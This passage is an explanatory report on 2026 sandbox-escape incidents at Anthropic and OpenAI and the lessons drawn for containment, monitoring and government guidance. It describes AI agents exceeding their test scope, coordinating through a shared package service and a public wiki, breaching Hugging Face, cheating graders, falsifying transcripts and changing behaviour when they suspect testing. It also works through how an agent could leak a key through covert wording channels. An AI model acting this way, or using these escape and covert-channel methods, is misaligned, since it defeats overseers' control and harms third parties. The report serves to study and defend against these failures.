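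The environment should be able to contact only the service that runs the model, and the keys for that service should stay outside the environment, as the GitHub token does in Claude Code's cloud sessions. In the Mythos 5 incident, the model found credentials inside the environment that gave it access to the real internet. This rule covers only the keys for the model's own service, but testers could also keep out any other credential that works outside the test.

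Prompts should state the scope of a test as instructions that name the permitted targets, actions and networks. For example, a prompt should include "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A configuration mistake can make the second sentence false, and the model may then use it as evidence that a real website is simulated. The instruction still applies even if the connection is open. A clear list of targets would also have helped in the test with the shared company name.

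Instructions become less effective as a run continues. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the scope immediately before Mythos 5's next action, the model stopped in 90% of replays, but it stopped in only 40% when three of its own turns separated the reminder from the action. The runs in the four incidents lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so an instruction at the start cannot replace a network limit.

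When a target is offline, an agent often looks for another way to finish. Opus 4.7 and the research model both turned to the internet after failing to reach their fictional targets. Testers should therefore confirm in advance that each challenge has a solution. UK AISI has added a similar check, although its own runs show that agents may overstep even when a permitted solution exists.

A monitor should follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the test, compare them with the permitted scope, and end the run if the model exceeds it. In Anthropic's version, a classifier blocks an out-of-scope action before the harness carries it out and alerts a person. Monitoring during the test addresses the long delay before anyone discovered the incidents.

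Anthropic tested several monitors on records of the three July incidents. Its live monitors reliably caught the behavior, and the reviewer from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. Anthropic built the live monitors after the incidents, so their success on these cases is weak evidence that they would catch a different kind of failure.

Monitors that read the model's reasoning after a run would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. Auto mode's reviewer does not receive the agent's prose, so it can't be misled in this way. A monitor for security tests could likewise assess the network traffic separately from the model's explanation.

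Someone must also be able to shut down a test when a monitor raises an alarm. *Securing AI testing environments*, Australian government guidance from November 2026, recommends rehearsing emergency shutdowns and using short-lived credentials that operators can quickly revoke.

For tests that still need the internet, Anthropic will work with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves its permitted scope. UK AISI resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October, after adding tighter network controls and live monitoring, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Open internet access is no longer standard in its security tests, and staff must justify each decision to grant it.

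## A shared service inside isolation: OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, during internal security tests, OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's test environments had no direct internet connection, unlike Anthropic's, which a mistake had left open to the internet. The models got out through a software installation service that OpenAI had deliberately given them.

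### The intended design

OpenAI trains and tests many of its models in sandboxes, which *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as isolated virtual computers in the cloud. OpenAI disables internet access for some tasks. It lets some agents delegate work to one another, but intends most of them to work alone.

Even an agent without internet access may need to install software packages, so OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, JFrog's package service, and let the sandboxes connect to it. Artifactory could reach the internet because it had to download packages from public registries. This setup resembles a private mirror for skills.

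The July test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 capture-the-flag tasks in which an agent has to exploit a weakness in software. As in Anthropic's tests, the models ran without the usual filters against hacking. An internal research model did most of what followed, though GPT-5.6 Sol, which is comparable in scale, also took part.

The agents used the package service to exchange messages, exploited flaws in it to reach the internet, and from there broke into Hugging Face's servers and an application on another cloud platform. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face. They also gained administrator access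 to one of OpenAI's research clusters, but OpenAI says the incident did not affect its customers' data.

### A service that many sandboxes can write to

Agents in two sandboxes with no connection between them can still communicate if one can leave something where the other will find it. The agents could do this in Artifactory with only the permissions for installing packages. Wijk and colleagues understand that its developer did not design it to keep users' activity apart. Fixing flaws in the software would therefore not have been enough to separate the agents. Saltzer and Schroeder's advice to minimize shared mechanisms applies to supporting services as much as to kernels.

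Communication makes a large group of agents much more dangerous than the same number working alone. Suppose a breakout requires two separate discoveries, each agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one, and 1,200 agents try. If they are isolated, a single agent has to make both discoveries, and the chance of a breakout is about 0.12%. If they share what they find, one agent can make the first discovery and another the second, and the chance rises to about 49%.

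These numbers are invented, and copies of one model are not independent, since they tend to try similar things. But Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones they could not have reached alone. Some agents risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gain information for the others.

The package service also outlasted the individual runs. Deleting a sandbox after each run removes whatever the agent wrote in it, but the notes in Artifactory remained for later agents. The agents in effect had a persistent memory that nobody had planned or was inspecting.

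The notes entered the agents' contexts, where they could have the same effect as any other untrusted text. OpenAI describes an agent that recognized it should not run unauthorized code on Hugging Face's systems and paused, then continued when another agent told it to go ahead. Other agents read the message board and refused to take part.

A designer can avoid this kind of connection by giving each sandbox its own copy of a service, or by installing packages before the agent starts and then disconnecting the service, as Codex does in the cloud. A shared service that sandboxes can only download from is safer than one they can write to, but it can still pass information between sandboxes if users can see traces of one another's downloads.

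### A service with internet access

OpenAI had blocked the sandboxes from connecting directly to the internet, but anyone who controlled Artifactory could connect through it. The network limit therefore depended on Artifactory's security. The agents found previously unknown flaws in Artifactory, so keeping up with security updates would not have prevented the breakout.

A bug in the proxy that filters Claude Code's traffic can also open the boundary, but unlike a package service, that proxy is designed to refuse connections rather than make them. An operator who lets sandboxes reach a package service has to treat it as part of the boundary. For example, a separate firewall could limit the service to a few public registries, so an agent that took it over would gain little.

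### Warning signs from May to July

OpenAI had several chances to discover the problem before the breach of Hugging Face, which took place between July 11 and July 13.

| Date | What people at OpenAI noticed | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response remained unaware of the message board |
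| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and a message board | On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| July 4–5 | Heavy agent activity put the package service out of action | The security team removed exposed credentials, blocked a known flaw and later rebuilt the service. Tests resumed on July 7 |
| July 19 | An alert flagged unusual activity involving credentials | OpenAI began stopping the test runs |
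| July 20 | Investigators connected the activity to the breach at Hugging Face | OpenAI notified Hugging Face, and disclosed its involvement the next day |

Hugging Face had announced the intrusion on July 16, so the victim made it public before OpenAI knew that its own models were responsible.

The July repair treated Artifactory as a compromised server. Rebuilding it wiped the message board, but only as a side effect, and by July 8 the agents had set up another. The sandboxes still shared a service with internet access.

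OpenAI says the leaders responsible for the July response did not know about the message board or understand what the communication between agents meant. One team had already seen it in May, and responders had identified it again in June.

Part of the reason may be how OpenAI classified such behavior. In a September statement reproduced in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company said it had "treated misalignment largely as a research question" and reported it in research publications. Staff with that view could reasonably have treated an agent leaving notes for others as a finding to study and seen no need to alert anyone urgently. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, such behavior also does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incidents.

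OpenAI may also have seen the signs as less urgent because they were familiar. In a letter to OpenAI, US Senator Blumenthal (2026) cites a *Time* report in which an OpenAI employee said that "related incidents have been happening for a while". In August OpenAI was still reviewing why it had not responded earlier, so its explanation is incomplete.

### Tasks that no model had solved

Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident, so agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss one of these tasks as one of the other 700.

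Some of the unsolved tasks may have been very hard and others impossible. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents looking for ways to cheat had usually been given an impossible task by accident. It can be difficult to tell in advance whether a software weakness is exploitable. OpenAI found that its agents rarely gave up, and that some pursued riskier strategies the longer they reasoned.

Most of the agents had already obtained the correct flag by cheating. They believed the scorer would also check how they had found it, and continued their attack for days to get around this check. OpenAI's version of the scorer had no such check, so the attack gained them nothing.

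OpenAI says attempts to look up solutions online were a primary driver of the incident. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. If they are right, keeping the answers off the internet would not have removed the motive, though a clear way to report a broken task might have.

Training also contributed. During one of the training runs that produced the internal model, attempts to probe the infrastructure and serious cases of unauthorized communication both became more common. OpenAI believes the communication arose from training that allowed agents to work together. It detected these trends only when it reviewed the records after the incident.

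### Safeguards that were missing from the test

OpenAI's products run models with instructions and controls that the test lacked. After the incident, OpenAI measured how often its models compromised infrastructure during ExploitGym tasks. The rate could fall more than 100-fold with the harness and system prompt (standing instructions) that OpenAI uses in production. The technical report calls these experiments preliminary. It refers to Codex's harness, while the announcement refers to ChatGPT's.

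A 100-fold reduction may not be enough for a test of this size. If 1,000 agents in a batch would otherwise tamper with the infrastructure, about ten still would, and one is enough to leave a discovery where the others can find it. The reduction helps much more if the sandboxes are properly separated.

Some production safeguards, such as filters that block hacking, are also unsuitable for this kind of test because they would block the task itself. Instructions to stay within the permitted targets would not block the task, nor would a reviewer that checks for actions outside those targets. OpenAI ran Codex's auto-review on records from the incident and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested.

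OpenAI did not use another of its safeguards, chain-of-thought monitoring, in these tests. The monitors read the reasoning a model writes as it works, along with its actions. They already covered many training runs and most internal use of coding agents. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

That claim has two weaknesses. OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to make its monitors better at detecting this kind of behavior, so their success on the same incident does not show how well they would catch a different one. The estimate also assumes that staff would have acted on the alert, but on June 27 they received one, found the message board and let the run continue.

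OpenAI made all these measurements itself, although outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, validated its understanding of the incident at its request. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of the safety organization Redwood Research, was under contract to METR. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and relied heavily on AI agents to analyze more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI excluded its own investigation, its planned repairs and the later compromise of its research cluster from their review.

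### Isolation in several independent layers

The new design in OpenAI's technical report assumes that an agent may take over a sandbox, a service or a whole machine. High-risk code must now run in sandboxes based on virtual machines, with separate sets of network limits applied at the sandbox and in the surrounding cluster of computers.

If an agent takes control of its sandbox and disables the first set of limits, the second still applies. OpenAI has added controls to prevent a compromised program from changing its own network limits or opening new routes. Having two sets of limits helps only if they are independent, because a flaw in software they share could defeat both.

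OpenAI no longer allows high-risk sandboxes any route to the internet, directly or through another service. The only exception is a service that supplies stored copies of web content for specific purposes. OpenAI is isolating, restricting or replacing the other services these sandboxes can reach. If many sandboxes share the web content service, it could recreate the original problem, so it has to keep its users apart and withstand new kinds of attack.

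OpenAI's tests of the old sandbox did not reveal the flaws in Artifactory. The company is now building tools that use its own models to attack the sandbox boundaries regularly, including supporting services and configuration. If a model can find new ways out, defenders can use it to discover them, provided they run it first and in a place where an escape would do no harm. OpenAI is also adding decoys that raise an alarm when an agent touches them, and automated checks that the limits still work.

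Several of these measures were unfinished when OpenAI described them in August. Some research had resumed under the new controls, but the largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behavior, was still on hold.

### Required monitoring and the 30-minute rule

OpenAI now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It requires monitoring whenever models in the class of its newer Astra use tools.

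The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. This reverses the default from June 27, when the run continued because nobody saw a need to stop it.

The technical report also sets a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes after the monitors flag a concern. Even if both targets are met, an agent could therefore have about an hour before anyone stops it. In July the main message board attracted more than 50 agents and over 1,000 messages within a few hours, so stopping the agents after an hour could have limited the spread but not prevented it. OpenAI is working on software that ends a test automatically if nobody answers the alert, and on tools that can stop all runs of a given type at once.

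New rules will define which behaviors staff must escalate, including attempts to get past a boundary and unauthorized coordination between agents. They will also specify who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. In training, OpenAI is rewarding models for recognizing broken tasks and stopping safely, and teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorized agents.

This kind of monitoring depends on accurate records and readable reasoning. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the evaluated transcripts, always on a small scale. A monitor is more reliable if it also collects evidence that the agent cannot edit, such as network traffic recorded outside the sandbox.

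Models' reasoning may also be getting harder to read. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, a week after publishing its repair plan. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that, in the company's own tests, the model's reasoning revealed substantially less than before about possible misbehavior. Blumenthal asked OpenAI why it had released a model that was harder to monitor so soon after the incident.

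### Disclosures since August

In September Reuters revealed that OpenAI agents had also exchanged tips outside the company, using a largely dormant German programming wiki as a message board for about two months. Nolan reports that independent researchers attributed more than 15,000 edits to AI agents. Securing the package service would not have closed this channel, because agents in sandboxes with internet access can communicate through any public site that accepts contributions.

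The agents' activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers took this as evidence that employees had found out and intervened. OpenAI confirmed the incident only after the Reuters report and did not say when it had found out. The company has promised a framework for disclosing such cases.

OpenAI has since searched its records more widely. By late September it had notified dozens of outside organizations, according to *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). The cases ranged from bypassed access controls to unwanted posts on other people's websites. In some cases, agents had sent training and evaluation data to outside services. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* still ranks the Hugging Face breach as the most severe case the company has identified.

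A notification does not always mean that an agent broke into something. *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (Huamani and Burke, 2026) reports that agents read public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau, and that OpenAI found no evidence of a compromise at the commission. The research lab Transluce separately found a failed attempt to hack a Department of Education website, apparently by OpenAI agents.

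The European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about their incidents in October. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission is preparing formal investigations of both companies. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing their replies.

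## Can confinement be enough? The argument and the evidence

The 2026 incidents started a dispute about how much a sandbox can achieve. The cryptographer Matthew Green set out to judge it in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* (Green, 2026). One side regards containment as ordinary security engineering that the AI companies did badly. The other thinks containment is not enough on its own, because capable agents will find flaws in it and useful agents need outside connections.

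### The case for better containment

*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) reports that security practitioners mostly blame the incidents on a lack of basic precautions. Much evidence supports this view. A mistake left Anthropic's tests connected to the internet, and OpenAI gave its sandboxes a shared service that could reach the internet. Green adds that when OpenAI rebuilt that service in July, it did not patch a Linux kernel flaw that had been public for weeks.

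Willison (2026) quotes two people who also point to weak defenses. The technology chief of Modal, a cloud platform that an OpenAI agent used during the attack, said that Modal's isolation had held but that a customer had let anyone on the internet run code in its sandboxes. The security researcher Thomas Ptacek believes that a freely available model from 2025 could have escaped in the same way with a suitable harness. He calls the escape "only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes".

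The alternatives to containment are also unreliable. The blog post *ai safety vs security* argues that a low failure rate is not enough unless there is a clear path to zero, at least in predictable circumstances. It also argues that detection cannot replace containment, and quotes Anthropic's admission that human reviewers dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms.

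Automatic reviewers can fail too. In August 2026 Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code's auto mode that he says works 80% of the time. In a few runs, the agent detected the malicious program and tried to stop it, but auto mode blocked the attempt. Willison reports that Rehberger recommends running unattended agents in a sandbox with limited network access and no credentials within reach.

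### The case that containment is not enough

Many people in AI safety see the same incidents mainly as failures of alignment, the effort to make models pursue what their developers intend. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, these people worry that agents will learn to reason covertly, and that incidents will become more common and more damaging as agents improve. A sandbox that contains current agents may therefore fail to contain later ones.

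Tests in 2026 found that capable models could get out of ordinary containers and virtual machines, in one case even after the tester had updated the software. Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, concludes from that case that people should treat such agents like an "advanced persistent threat", the security term for a skilled and patient attacker. He had told the model to get out, so his test measured whether it could escape, not whether it was inclined to. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, endorses the conclusion and quotes Dinaburg's explanation that an ordinary virtual machine exposes too much software to attack, and even a display adds more.

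Green points out that stronger sandboxes would not stop agents from influencing one another through shared services. OpenAI's agents worked in separate sandboxes, but instructions they left for one another in the package service changed what other agents did. Personal agents could pass on instructions in the same way through email, Slack or shared documents. An instruction that takes over an agent and makes it forward the same instruction would be a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself, and it could spread even if every agent stayed inside its own sandbox. Green notes that OpenAI's alignment researchers have shown that models will pass on such instructions, though at the end of September he knew of no case outside research.

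### How the two sides answer each other

Supporters of alignment can accept that better security would have prevented the Hugging Face breach, but reply that OpenAI had every reason to take precautions and still did not. Kapoor and Narayanan, who think known methods would have prevented the breach, admit they had been too confident that companies would use them.

Supporters of containment can reply that imperfect alignment offers no guarantee either. *Guillotine* (Mickens, Radway and Netravali, 2025) cites research showing that if training leaves any chance of a bad behavior, an attacker can always find a prompt that produces it. The paper proposes a new kind of hypervisor for powerful models as a supplement to alignment.

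Kapoor and Narayanan take a middle position. They expect additional work on control to achieve more than additional work on alignment, but they don't think companies can simply apply 30-year-old security methods to agents. They are cautiously optimistic that control can keep up with capabilities, partly because the public learned about rogue agents while the agents were still bad at hiding their traces and far from causing serious harm. But agents that hid their traces well would not appear in this evidence. Early warnings also help only if someone acts on them, and OpenAI missed several.

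Much of the disagreement depends on what the agent is for. A model attacking simulated computers can do nearly all its work behind a sealed boundary. An email assistant has to read messages from strangers and send replies, so its operator cannot seal it off in the same way.

### Lampson's confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes this difficulty for a customer who runs a program written by someone else, which it calls a service. The operating system can stop the service from reading files that the customer has not shared. But the service needs some of the customer's data to do its job, and it may secretly pass that data to its owner. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak usually leaves no sign that the customer can see. The confinement problem is how to prevent the service from leaking data, whatever its code does.

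With an agent, the user is the customer and the agent is the service. The leak might go to whoever wrote an injected instruction. Lampson identifies three kinds of channel through which a service can leak data.

- **Storage.** The service writes data where another program can read it, immediately or later. Even a file lock, which stops two programs from using a file at once, can carry a bit of information, because another program can check whether the file is in use. OpenAI's agents used storage when they left messages in the package service.
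- **Legitimate outputs.** The service has to send its owner a bill, and the amount can encode some of the customer's data. A standard format for bills would reduce the leak to a few bits or a few tens of bits. An agent's legitimate outputs include emails, search queries and code changes.
- **Covert channels.** These are side effects that nobody intended to carry information. For instance, the service can vary how hard it works the machine, and another program can measure the change in speed. Specialists now usually count many storage channels as covert too.

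A supporting service can also carry traffic its designers did not intend. Green recounts that OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model in September 2026 after an agent used the internet's address-lookup system to reach an outside chatbot.

Lampson's simplest solution is total isolation, in which the confined program may not call any other program. He calls this "quite impractical" because it forbids even requests to the operating system, since some of those can leak data. He then proposes weaker rules.

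1. The program keeps no memory from one call to the next. An agent with persistent memory breaks this rule.
2. If the program calls another program that the customer does not trust, that program must be confined too. OpenAI's package service broke this rule.
3. The customer determines everything that the program puts into its legitimate and covert channels. Lampson calls this masking. For example, the customer can calculate the bill from published prices, and the service can refuse the job if it disagrees.
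4. The operating system enforces the customer's choices, if necessary by slowing the program down or creating pointless disk activity to hide its behavior.

Enforcement can add a lot of overhead. To hide differences in timing completely, the system would have to conceal how long the program really took, but an outside observer can time it with a clock. If customers can tolerate some leakage, Lampson suggests limiting how much information the covert channels can carry, which adds less overhead.

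### A 256-bit key in 256 messages

Suppose an agent can read a 256-bit encryption key and sends a short status message about each order. It ends a message with "Thanks" to signal a 1 and leaves the word out to signal a 0. An accomplice who receives the messages and knows the code has the whole key after 256 of them. Each message looks harmless, and a filter that searches for the key will not find it.

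An agent can leak data faster when it has more freedom in how it words its messages. If it can choose among *n* equally acceptable wordings, each message can carry log₂ *n* bits. With 16 wordings, each message can carry 4 bits, so the agent needs only 64 messages to leak 256 bits.

The harness could add noise by changing the ending at random in 10% of the messages. Information theory gives the capacity of such a channel as 1 − *H*(*p*) bits per message, where *p* is the error rate and

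*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

For *p* = 0.1 the capacity is about 0.53 bits, so sending the key reliably takes at least about 480 messages. The noise slows the leak but doesn't stop it. Lampson makes the same point about system load, where a suitable code can get the information through reliably unless the program's effect is exactly zero.

With masking, the harness chooses every ending itself, so the agent's choice has no effect and the capacity of this channel is zero. Masking the whole message would prevent the agent from writing its own messages.

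Limiting capacity protects a large secret much better than a small one. A one-megabyte file contains 8 million bits, so leaking it at one bit per message would take 8 million messages. An operator might tolerate that rate for source code but not for a key, which is a good reason to keep keys out of the sandbox. A limit of ten messages per task would not protect the key if the agent could keep notes between tasks, because it could leak the whole key over 26 tasks.

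This example shows what is possible, but the agents in the 2026 incidents mostly communicated much more openly. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but also lists the possibility that they are stronger than Anthropic believes.

### What stronger methods can fix

Confinement has three separate limits. The boundary may have flaws, the agent may do harm through actions it is allowed to take, and the connections it needs for its work may leak secrets or let in outside instructions. Each of the main ways to strengthen confinement helps with only some of these limits.

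| Method | Flaws in the boundary | Harm through permitted actions | Leaks through necessary connections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified small kernel | Rules out many flaws in the kernel itself | No help | Can close some storage channels between programs, but not permitted messages |
| Physical separation | Removes flaws in shared kernels and processors | No help with actions the agent may still take | Closes network channels only if there is no connection |
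| Narrower permissions | Leaves the agent less software to attack | Prevents harm that the task does not require the agent to be able to do | Reduces the number of channels and what they can carry |

**Verified kernels.** Formal verification is a mathematical proof, checked by a computer, that a program matches its specification. It is much easier for a small kernel than for Linux, which has tens of millions of lines of code. The best-known verified kernel, seL4, had about 8,700 lines of C when its developers completed their first proof in 2009. The proof assumes that the hardware works correctly, and it does not cover the drivers, virtual devices and services around the kernel. A verified kernel also does not stop an agent from misusing the permissions it has been given, such as permission to send email.

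Verification has been too expensive for most larger programs, but that may change. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that Anthropic's newest models formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. If models can do similar work on software, developers could verify much more of the boundary. A separate program checks each proof, so developers would not have to trust the model that wrote it, but they would still have to make sure the specification is right.

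**Physical separation.** Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (BKC, 2025) compares Guillotine with the containment structures of nuclear power plants. Guillotine is air-gapped (it has no network connection) and uses hardware to enforce its limits. But someone still has to take the model's results out, and a written report can carry hidden information just as the status messages can. An air gap is better suited to a dangerous test than to an assistant that answers email.

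**Narrower permissions.** CoSAI, an industry coalition for secure AI, distinguishes between whether an agent can reach a resource and what it may do there. In its example, an agent handled gym reservations. Its permissions limited which service it could call, but not whose reservation it could act on. A better rule would specify the person, the action, the resource and the conditions. If the agent delegates work to another, the second agent should get no more authority than the first.

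Permissions have been getting wider. Anthropic wrote in May 2026 that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, but that such access had become routine. Better models are less likely to fail, but wider access increases the damage a failure could do. Narrow permissions limit that damage, but an agent that deploys software needs permission to deploy it and can misuse that permission.

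The connections a sandbox needs can also contain flaws. ChatGPT displays some web pages in a sandbox that can exchange messages with the main page. The security company Parameter Labs found that the main page did not check those messages carefully enough, so an attacker could have read a user's private data. OpenAI fixed the flaw and paid a $5,000 reward, according to Willison.

### Whether models respect limits they could cross

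If a boundary has an opening, the result depends on whether the agent uses it. Anthropic tested this in November 2026 by giving models a deliberately weakened sandbox. Help Net Security reports the results in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

| Model | Scenarios in which it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox |
|---|---|
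| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Kovacs (2026) notes in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that the same model also became better at finding software flaws. A model can therefore become more able to find a way out of a sandbox while becoming less likely to use it.

Suppose 1% of 100,000 runs have an opening like those in Anthropic's test. A model that crosses the boundary in 39% of such cases would do so in 390 runs, and a model with a 3.1% rate would do so in 31. Closing nine-tenths of the openings would reduce these numbers to 39 and about 3. The benefits of restraint and containment multiply here only because the example assumes that the number of openings does not depend on the model. In practice, a model that is better at finding flaws will find more openings.

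The 39% figure for Mythos 5 is consistent with the UK AI Security Institute's tests with real internet access, where the model overstepped in about a fifth of its runs. The two rates measure different things, but both show that Mythos 5 often crossed limits it could have respected.

### What awareness of testing does to the evidence

A model that recognizes a test may behave differently in ordinary use. According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 was more likely than other recent Claude models to voice suspicion that it was being tested, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes its real-world behavior harder to predict. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version considered the possibility that it was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases.

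A model may also recognize a test without saying so in writing. Anthropic therefore had an investigator examine records of its automated behavior audits with interpretability tools, which give information about a model's internal processing. A second model then scored each record. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that, according to these scores, awareness of being tested had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2, 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

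The model might have behaved well even without this awareness, so 43% of the results are not necessarily wrong. cheema complains that Anthropic provides almost no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changes the model's behavior.

The possible error is large. Suppose that test awareness also shaped the model's choices in 43% of the sandbox scenarios, and that the model never crossed the boundary in those. The crossing rate in the other 57% would then be 3.1/57, or about 5.4%. If the model considered that it might be in a test in 96% of scenarios, and behaved perfectly in all of them, the rate in the remaining 4% would be about 78%. These assumptions are extreme, and both awareness figures come from tests other than the sandbox one, but the calculations show that a low average can hide a much higher rate in situations that a model takes to be real.

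Recognizing a simulation can also make a model look worse than it is. Some of the models that crossed the boundary in the weakened sandbox may have recognized that the environment was simulated, as newer models did in Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident.

Anthropic wants its models to behave the same way whether or not they think someone is testing them. Evaluators could check this directly by running each scenario in several versions that differ only in how real they seem, then comparing how often the model crosses the boundary. A small difference would make the 3.1% figure much more informative, provided the model believed the more realistic versions were real.

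## What governments ask for: Five Eyes guidance, NIST and the EU

On May 1, 2026, two months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, six security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance published joint advice on AI agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote it with the US agencies CISA and NSA and the national cybersecurity centers of Canada, New Zealand and Britain.

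The agencies wrote the guidance for government, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, with separate advice for those who develop, sell and operate agents. CISA (2026) told organizations to implement the guidance, but it is not legally binding. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026), counts more than 100 recommendations and expects they may influence future regulation.

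### Five kinds of risk

| Risk | What can go wrong | An example from the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | The agent has more access than its task needs, or someone steals its identity | An attacker takes over a minor tool that a purchasing agent uses, then uses the agent's access to change contracts and approve payments |
| Design and configuration | The setup is insecure | A support agent checks permissions only at startup, so an attacker can exploit a permission that should have ended |
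| Behavior | The agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or obeys a harmful request | An agent that has to keep a system running turns off security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structure | A fault spreads through connected agents and tools | One agent invents a result, and other agents accept it as true |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents process a payment, and nobody can tell which of them made the mistake |

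The categories overlap. One example under behavior is an update agent that can write to most of the file system. A malicious employee asks it to install a security patch and also "clean up the firewall logs", and the agent deletes them. A better model might have refused, but removing the agent's unneeded access to the logs would have protected them regardless of the model's behavior.

### Advice on isolation, components and memory

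For isolation, the agencies recommend testing agents in a sandbox before deployment, separating high-risk agents from the rest, and giving agents no write access to logs. They do not specify how strong the boundary should be, so an ordinary container and a virtual machine would both satisfy the advice. They also do not single out services that several sandboxes share, such as the package service that OpenAI's agents exploited.

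The agencies recommend that agents be configured by default to stop and alert a person when they are uncertain. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges, and the system should check permissions on every request. The agencies also recommend cryptographic checks on the agent's code, task definition and constraints. These checks can detect an edited settings file but not an instruction injected through an email, because the email changes only the agent's context.

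Operators should keep a registry of trusted outside components and allow only approved tools and versions. Like pinning a skill, this does not protect against an approved version that is already malicious. The agencies also want tool descriptions in a standard format without persuasive language, because AI agents are more likely to choose tools with persuasive descriptions. A malicious publisher will ignore that request unless a registry or harness enforces it.

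The agencies mention memory as a source of text that enters the context window and recommend monitoring how agents use it, but they don't give it a section of its own. They give no specific advice on what an agent may save, how long an entry should last or how to remove a false one. Their general recommendation to keep a way back to a known good version could include memory, but operators would have to think of that themselves.

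### Advice on permissions and human approval

The advice on permissions is much more detailed. Each agent should have its own identity and keys, and the system should refuse any agent not in a trusted registry. Credentials for sensitive actions should be issued only when needed and expire when the job ends. If one agent delegates work to another, the delegation should also have an expiry time and a record of who granted it.

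In the purchasing example, these measures would make the attack harder. The agent could read contracts with its ordinary credentials but would need a new credential to approve a payment. The issuer of that credential would still have to distinguish a genuine request from the attacker's.

The agencies want designers or operators, rather than the agent, to decide which actions need human approval. They suggest requiring approval for actions where mistakes have serious consequences, such as system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records. For actions with moderate stakes, they suggest requiring several agents to agree. This check is weaker when the agents run on the same model, because they may all make the same mistake.

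The agencies recognize that agents can work faster than people can monitor them, but they do not discuss approval fatigue. An agent that browses the web may make hundreds of outgoing connections, too many for a person to review carefully. An allowlist of ordinary destinations would leave people fewer decisions to make.

### Reversibility and containment before efficiency

The agencies' central advice to organizations is to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly, and to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", until security practices, evaluation methods and standards mature. An operator who follows this advice asks how much damage an agent could do with its access and whether anyone could undo it, which doesn't require predicting how the agent will fail.

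Suppose a company wants an agent to cancel duplicate orders. The fastest design lets the agent cancel each order immediately. In a more reversible design, the agent marks the orders during the day and they are cancelled overnight, so staff have time to correct mistakes. A limit of 50 orders a day adds containment, because a fault can affect at most 50 orders in a day. The limit also reduces efficiency, because on a day with 80 duplicates, 30 would have to wait.

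Australia's cybersecurity center applied the guidance to a real case in August. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant that changed a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo it.

Many actions, such as sending a confidential email, cannot be reversed, so an operator has to rely on containment or prior approval for them. The agencies also suggest asking whether a task needs an agent at all, since eliminating a pointless process may be safer than automating it.

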